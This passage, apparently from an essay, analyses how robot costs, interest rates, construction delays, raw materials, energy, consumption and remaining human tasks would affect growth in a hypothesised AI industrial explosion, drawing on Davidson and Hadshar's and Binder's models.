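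Much lower figures usually leave out some costs. The consultancy Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour covers energy, software and maintenance but not the robot, according to Chaddha and Minevich. Prices for home cleaning are even less useful because they can include a human operator's pay. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) quotes €26 an hour, but *Gianna Capezio Rents $30 Humanoid Robot for Cleaning Service* (Reed, 2026) describes a $30-an-hour service in San Francisco in which a person controlled the humanoid remotely.

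### Repairs, supervision and installation

Todd is guessing that a robot would last three years, and the hourly hardware cost is inversely proportional to that lifespan. A $10,000 robot that runs around the clock and lasts one year costs $1.14 an hour in hardware alone. RethinkX gets about $0.25 an hour, before electricity and maintenance, by assuming that a robot works 22 hours a day for five years.

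The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that robots will soon be durable enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, he describes a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. If each repair cost $500, repairs would come to $26,000 a year, nearly eight times what Todd allows for a $10,000 robot, and would raise that robot's cost to about $3.40 an hour. That would still be cheap if the robot worked at human speed, but not if it worked at a fifth of that speed. Cotra thinks that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Better AI would make robots faster and might help them avoid damage, but it wouldn't stop a motor from wearing out.

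Supervision could add more to the hourly cost than repairs. Todd doesn't include it, and Epoch AI notes that cleaning robots on campuses and in offices have needed remote human control in many unusual situations. If one person at $20 an hour supervises 50 robots, each robot costs an extra $0.40 an hour, which is half of Todd's total for the $10,000 machine. If the robots are five times slower than people and each supervisor can handle only five, the employer needs one supervisor for every worker the robots replace and would save nothing even if the robots were free.

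Installation can also cost more than the robot. Ani Kelkar, in McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, recalls large projects that spent five dollars on safety systems and infrastructure for every dollar spent on a robot. At that ratio, a $10,000 robot would need $50,000 of preparation, which adds $1.90 an hour over three years of continuous work. Kelkar says that AI is improving the ratio. Agility's deployment fee is a tenth of Digit's price, though customers may have costs of their own. For conventional industrial robots, the consultancy Thunder Said Energy finds that replacing one full-time job takes about $100,000 of capital on average. This is six times the capital per job implied by Forethought's robot, which does the work of six people.

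### Why high returns make robot labour dearer

Todd's calculation also leaves out interest. Money spent on a robot could have earned a return elsewhere, so the annual cost of owning one is

annual cost = price × (interest + depreciation)

A robot that lasts three years depreciates by a third of its price each year. Interest adds little to that cost at a rate of 5%, but it would add much more in an industrial explosion. If reinvesting all output doubles the stock of robots in a year, $100 invested in robots becomes $200, and investors would not finance an employer's robot for less than a comparable return. A one-year doubling time therefore implies an interest rate of about 100%, and a two-year doubling time about 41%. The table adds interest to the earlier figures and still excludes the cost of computation.

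| Interest rate | $10,000 robot, per operating hour | $100,000 robot, per operating hour | $100,000 robot, per human-equivalent hour at 2X productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Todd's method) | $0.79 | $7.60 | $3.80 |
| 5% | $0.85 | $8.20 | $4.10 |
| 41% (two-year doubling) | $1.26 | $12.40 | $6.20 |
| 100% (one-year doubling) | $1.93 | $19.10 | $9.50 |

The formula somewhat overstates the increase, because it applies interest to the robot's full price even as the robot wears out. Still, a one-year doubling time makes robot labour about two and a half times as expensive as it would be without interest. Interest would also make computation more expensive. If Binder's $425,000 server lasts five years, a 100% interest rate raises its capital cost to about $1.90 per hour of brain-equivalent work, nearly three times the present rental price.

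If computation were free and Forethought's $100,000 robot were as productive as Davidson and Hadshar assume, it would still be cheaper than a worker paid $20 an hour as long as the interest rate was below about 280%. The margin is smaller for a slow robot. At an interest rate of 100%, a $10,000 robot that is five times slower than a person costs $9.70 per human-equivalent hour, about half the wage instead of a fifth. Computation at $2 per operating hour would raise that to about the worker's wage.

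## How much robot cost matters for economic growth

Employers compare a robot's hourly cost with a wage, but the speed of an industrial explosion depends on how much equipment it takes to build more equipment, and robots are only part of that equipment. In Davidson and Hadshar's calculation, halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate, because the same robots can build twice as many new ones in a year. The cost would halve after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

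Under this rule, if the first doubling takes a year and cost halves every three doublings (d = 3), each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit into less than five years. At d = 5 they would fit into less than eight years, and at d = 1 into less than two. These totals follow from the note's rule but don't appear in the note. Nothing can double forever, so the rule must fail at some point, and the outcome depends heavily on how early it does.

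### A starting point from factory data

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred estimate of the initial doubling time compares the value of a factory's physical capital with the value it adds in a year, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other firms. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so a copy would take about two years. (The note prints both figures as billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.)

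The two-year doubling time estimate ignores wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to make up for that. They also think AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to "roughly 1 year or less".

The drop in doubling time from two years to one therefore depends on the AI productivity gain, which is a guess. The method also underestimates doubling times by ignoring wear and counting only manufacturers' own capital, although factories depend on mines, roads and power stations. However, a factory that reinvested its earnings continuously would double in 1.4 years instead of two.

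### From a year to less than a second

Davidson and Hadshar next estimate how fast doublings could become before the Earth can hold no more robots. They expect energy to set the limit. The Earth receives 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If 5% of that powered robots that needed 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so cumulative production could grow a billion-fold, or about 30 doublings.

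| Doublings per halving | Fall in doubling time | Doubling time at the limit, starting from one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63-fold | 6 days |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 9 hours |
| 1 | Billion-fold | 0.03 seconds |

The 0.03 seconds is absurd, and a good reason to distrust the other two rows. One hundred trillion 80 kg robots would weigh 8 trillion tonnes, about ten times the 800 billion tonnes that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives as a minimum for the world's iron ore resources. Davidson and Hadshar reply in a footnote that robots could eventually be made of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, as people are, but such robots would have little in common with the machines at the start of the curve.

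Davidson and Hadshar settle on days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson later conceded in an online discussion that the true limit could be shorter or longer. AI might design something that reproduces faster than a fly, but a system able to rebuild an economy, which a fly can't do, might take longer to double.

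Their main caveat is that the extrapolation covers robots but not factories, other machines or infrastructure. If one essential kind of capital gets cheaper more slowly and nothing can replace it, it will hold back everything else. Damon Binder's model makes it possible to estimate how much this matters.

### Binder's input-output model

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the ore, coal and electricity that go into steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US tables covering 398 industries, together with data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes anything, output has only three uses:

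output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

In matrix form, this is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the inputs each one uses up, D the capital it wears out, B the capital it needs and g the growth rate. Binder solves for the maximum growth rate, the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, and for the mix of industries that achieves it.

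An example with invented numbers shows how robot costs affect one industry's growth. Suppose that each $1 of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of capital. That leaves 45 cents for new capital, so with free labour the industry would grow at 0.45/0.75, or 0.60 a year. Binder assumes that replacing $1 of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents of robots and 5 cents of computing equipment. If the industry paid 30 cents in such wages per $1 of output, replacing them would add 4.5 cents to the 75 cents of capital, and growth would fall to 0.57. If robots and computing equipment cost ten times as much, they would add 45 cents, and growth would fall to 0.38.

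The full model gives a similar pattern. These are growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets:

| How hard plants run | Free labour | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing 10 times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
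| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Emergency utilisation means every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, except for realistic maintenance stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between that and the theoretical maximum in the last row. Results are similar for other rich countries, though the data are coarser. With free labour and plants running as they do now, the growth rate is 0.39 in Germany, 0.50 in Japan and 0.68 in France.

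Binder's doubling time of about a year matches Davidson and Hadshar's, but the estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method. Arnscheidt also did much of the early work on the project that led to Binder's series, and Davidson commented on drafts of the series. Binder discussed it on Forethought's podcast, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The agreement mostly shows that people who share a method and similar data get similar answers. Binder's version is still stronger, because it includes the mines, power stations and builders that the factory ratio leaves out.

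### Cheaper robots soon stop mattering

At emergency utilisation, going from $30,000 robots to free labour raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Robots and data centres make up 1.9% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction accounts for 19.5% and machinery for 17.1%, which is 16 times machinery's present share. Once robots are fairly cheap, the growth rate depends mainly on how long it takes to reproduce buildings and machines.

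The model's results can also be used to make rough estimates of growth at other robot prices. In the single-industry example, the inverse of the growth rate rises linearly with the cost of robots and computing. A line through Binder's figures for free labour and tenfold costs comes within 1% of the figure for $30,000 robots. The table below uses that line and assumes that computing costs change in proportion to the robot's price.

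| Robot price | Maximum growth rate, emergency utilisation | Gain from halving robot and computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.46 | 30% |
| $100,000 | 0.66 | 12% |
| $30,000 | 0.78 | 4% |
| $10,000 | 0.83 | 1% |

Under Davidson and Hadshar's rule, every halving of robot cost would double the rate of economic growth. A fall from $100,000 to $10,000, which they would expect from a 1,000-fold scale-up at d = 3, would make growth ten times as fast. In Binder's model, the same fall would make growth about a quarter faster. Davidson and Hadshar's rule is correct if factories, machinery and buildings get cheaper as quickly as robots do, but that seems unlikely early in the expansion. Robot makers have produced almost nothing so far, so their cumulative output can double ten times while the rest of the economy barely changes. Builders and steelmakers have been producing for more than a century,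 so they would need to expand enormously to double their cumulative output even a few times.

Higher robot costs do slow growth, though. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter article for general readers, claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. That claim is hard to reconcile with a fall in the annual growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Slow robots have the same effect as expensive ones, so the column for tenfold costs also applies to a $30,000 robot that works at a tenth of human speed.

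### Construction delays and the starting mix

Construction delays can slow growth as much as expensive robots do. Capital in an unfinished factory produces nothing, and the wait matters more in an economy that doubles every year. Binder estimates that the average delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. With no delay for equipment, an average delay of six months for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68. A delay of two years lowers it to 0.49, almost as much as a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs would.

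Binder combines the main adjustments as follows:

| Adjustments, added in order | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| $30,000 robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays of 6 months for buildings, 1 month for equipment | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

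The doubling times in the last row are 2.2 and 1.2 years. At emergency utilisation, adjusting for robot and computing costs changes the doubling time less than any other adjustment.

The economy would not reach any of these rates immediately, because today it produces too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then two years to double again. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

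### When cheap labour replaces machines

So far, the model uses the production methods of 2017, when high wages and low interest rates led firms to buy durable machines that saved labour. If robots did the work at about 8% of today's wage and capital could double in a year, firms would do better to use more labour and fewer, shorter-lived machines. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers. With cheap robot labour, it would be more economical than a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery.

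Binder later recalculated the maximum growth rate with methods chosen for cheap labour, using US tables going back to 1947. The central estimate was between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The best-supported change is to drop the offices, driver's cabs and payroll services that exist only because people do the work. With construction times cut to the fastest anyone has demonstrated, this change alone gives 0.88 a year. Other parts are much weaker. The estimates of how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment by making it less durable came from the AI model Claude and were not based on measurements.

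Robot cost therefore matters more than the price table suggests. Cheaper robots save money on the robots themselves, and they also reduce the need for other machines if production methods are flexible. This effect is limited because labour cannot replace equipment such as furnaces and power lines.

### Raw materials and energy

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages of raw materials will stop the expansion, because producers have always found new deposits or substitutes. Binder supports this view for metals. Of the bulk metals, copper has the most constrained supply. In an economy ten times the present size, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital, because the remaining ores are poorer. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Over the first several doublings, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only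 about 0.02.

A commenter on the Forethought note raised a harder problem, which is that it takes over a decade to get from exploration to a feasible mine, then more than four years for planning, permits and construction. Davidson answered that a three-year construction time doesn't rule out the economy doubling every year, because miners could build enough mines in each three-year cycle to supply an economy eight times as large. This works only if they already know where the ore is. Robots could speed up drilling and surveying, but nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

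Oil is scarcer than metal. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size would require roughly 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels of oil, but only about 1.5 trillion remain. Replacing fossil fuels would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries, assuming costs projected for 2030 and no construction delays. Binder's combined table assumes a much smaller reduction, so its figure of 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that needs more oil than remains.

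Another commenter pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it (its payback time), and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. The limit is slightly looser, because new panels start generating before the whole set has doubled. If all the energy went into making panels, the growth rate could reach 1 divided by the payback time in years, so the number of panels could double in about eight months with a one-year payback and in 2.8 years with a four-year payback. Binder's solar figure of 0.45 is therefore possible with the best panels but not with the worst.

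Other commenters replied that the payback time isn't fixed by physics, and that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in days. That is a fair point about distant technology, but for the first few doublings the panels would be much like today's.

### How much would people consume?

Davidson acknowledges that the one-year doubling time assumes all output goes into growth. Today only about 20% does, and at that rate each doubling would take five years. Even that estimate is slightly too low, because part of the 20% has to replace worn-out equipment. The result is similar in Binder's model of the transition, where energy output doubles in just under six years if people consume 80% of GDP.

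Binder expects a much higher rate of reinvestment, because countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind those that didn't. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half and doubled every 20 months, the first would be about twice as large after two years. The argument is plausible for rival states, but a government that answers to voters may find it hard to limit consumption while output is rising fast. Reinvesting everything instead of 20% would make growth five times as fast, a far larger effect than any plausible change in the price of robots.

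### Tasks that people still do

Many economists expect much slower growth because they doubt that automation will be complete. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks in production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set out the economists' case in detail. In their model, every task is essential and an abundance of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks hold back output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of

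(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Automating a third of GDP would then raise output by only about 19% (they print 18%).

In a simulation where automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% by 2040 and become infinite around 2060, but only if machines took over the last human tasks too. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) likewise argues that growth can't accelerate until machines do the vast majority of tasks. One version of the computer scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. In a response to it, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%, mainly because he or she expects automation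 to come sooner.

Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would matter less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain from automating 95% of tasks, but it keeps the number of people doing the remaining 5% fixed. If people had previously done all the tasks and everyone moved to the remaining ones, the same model would give about a 72-fold gain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because machines already do many tasks and not every freed worker could do the remaining ones.

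It also matters which tasks remain for people. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. Binder is forecasting physical output, and a shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold down GDP without stopping robots from making steel. But a shortage of electricians would slow the construction of every new factory, however cheap the robots were.
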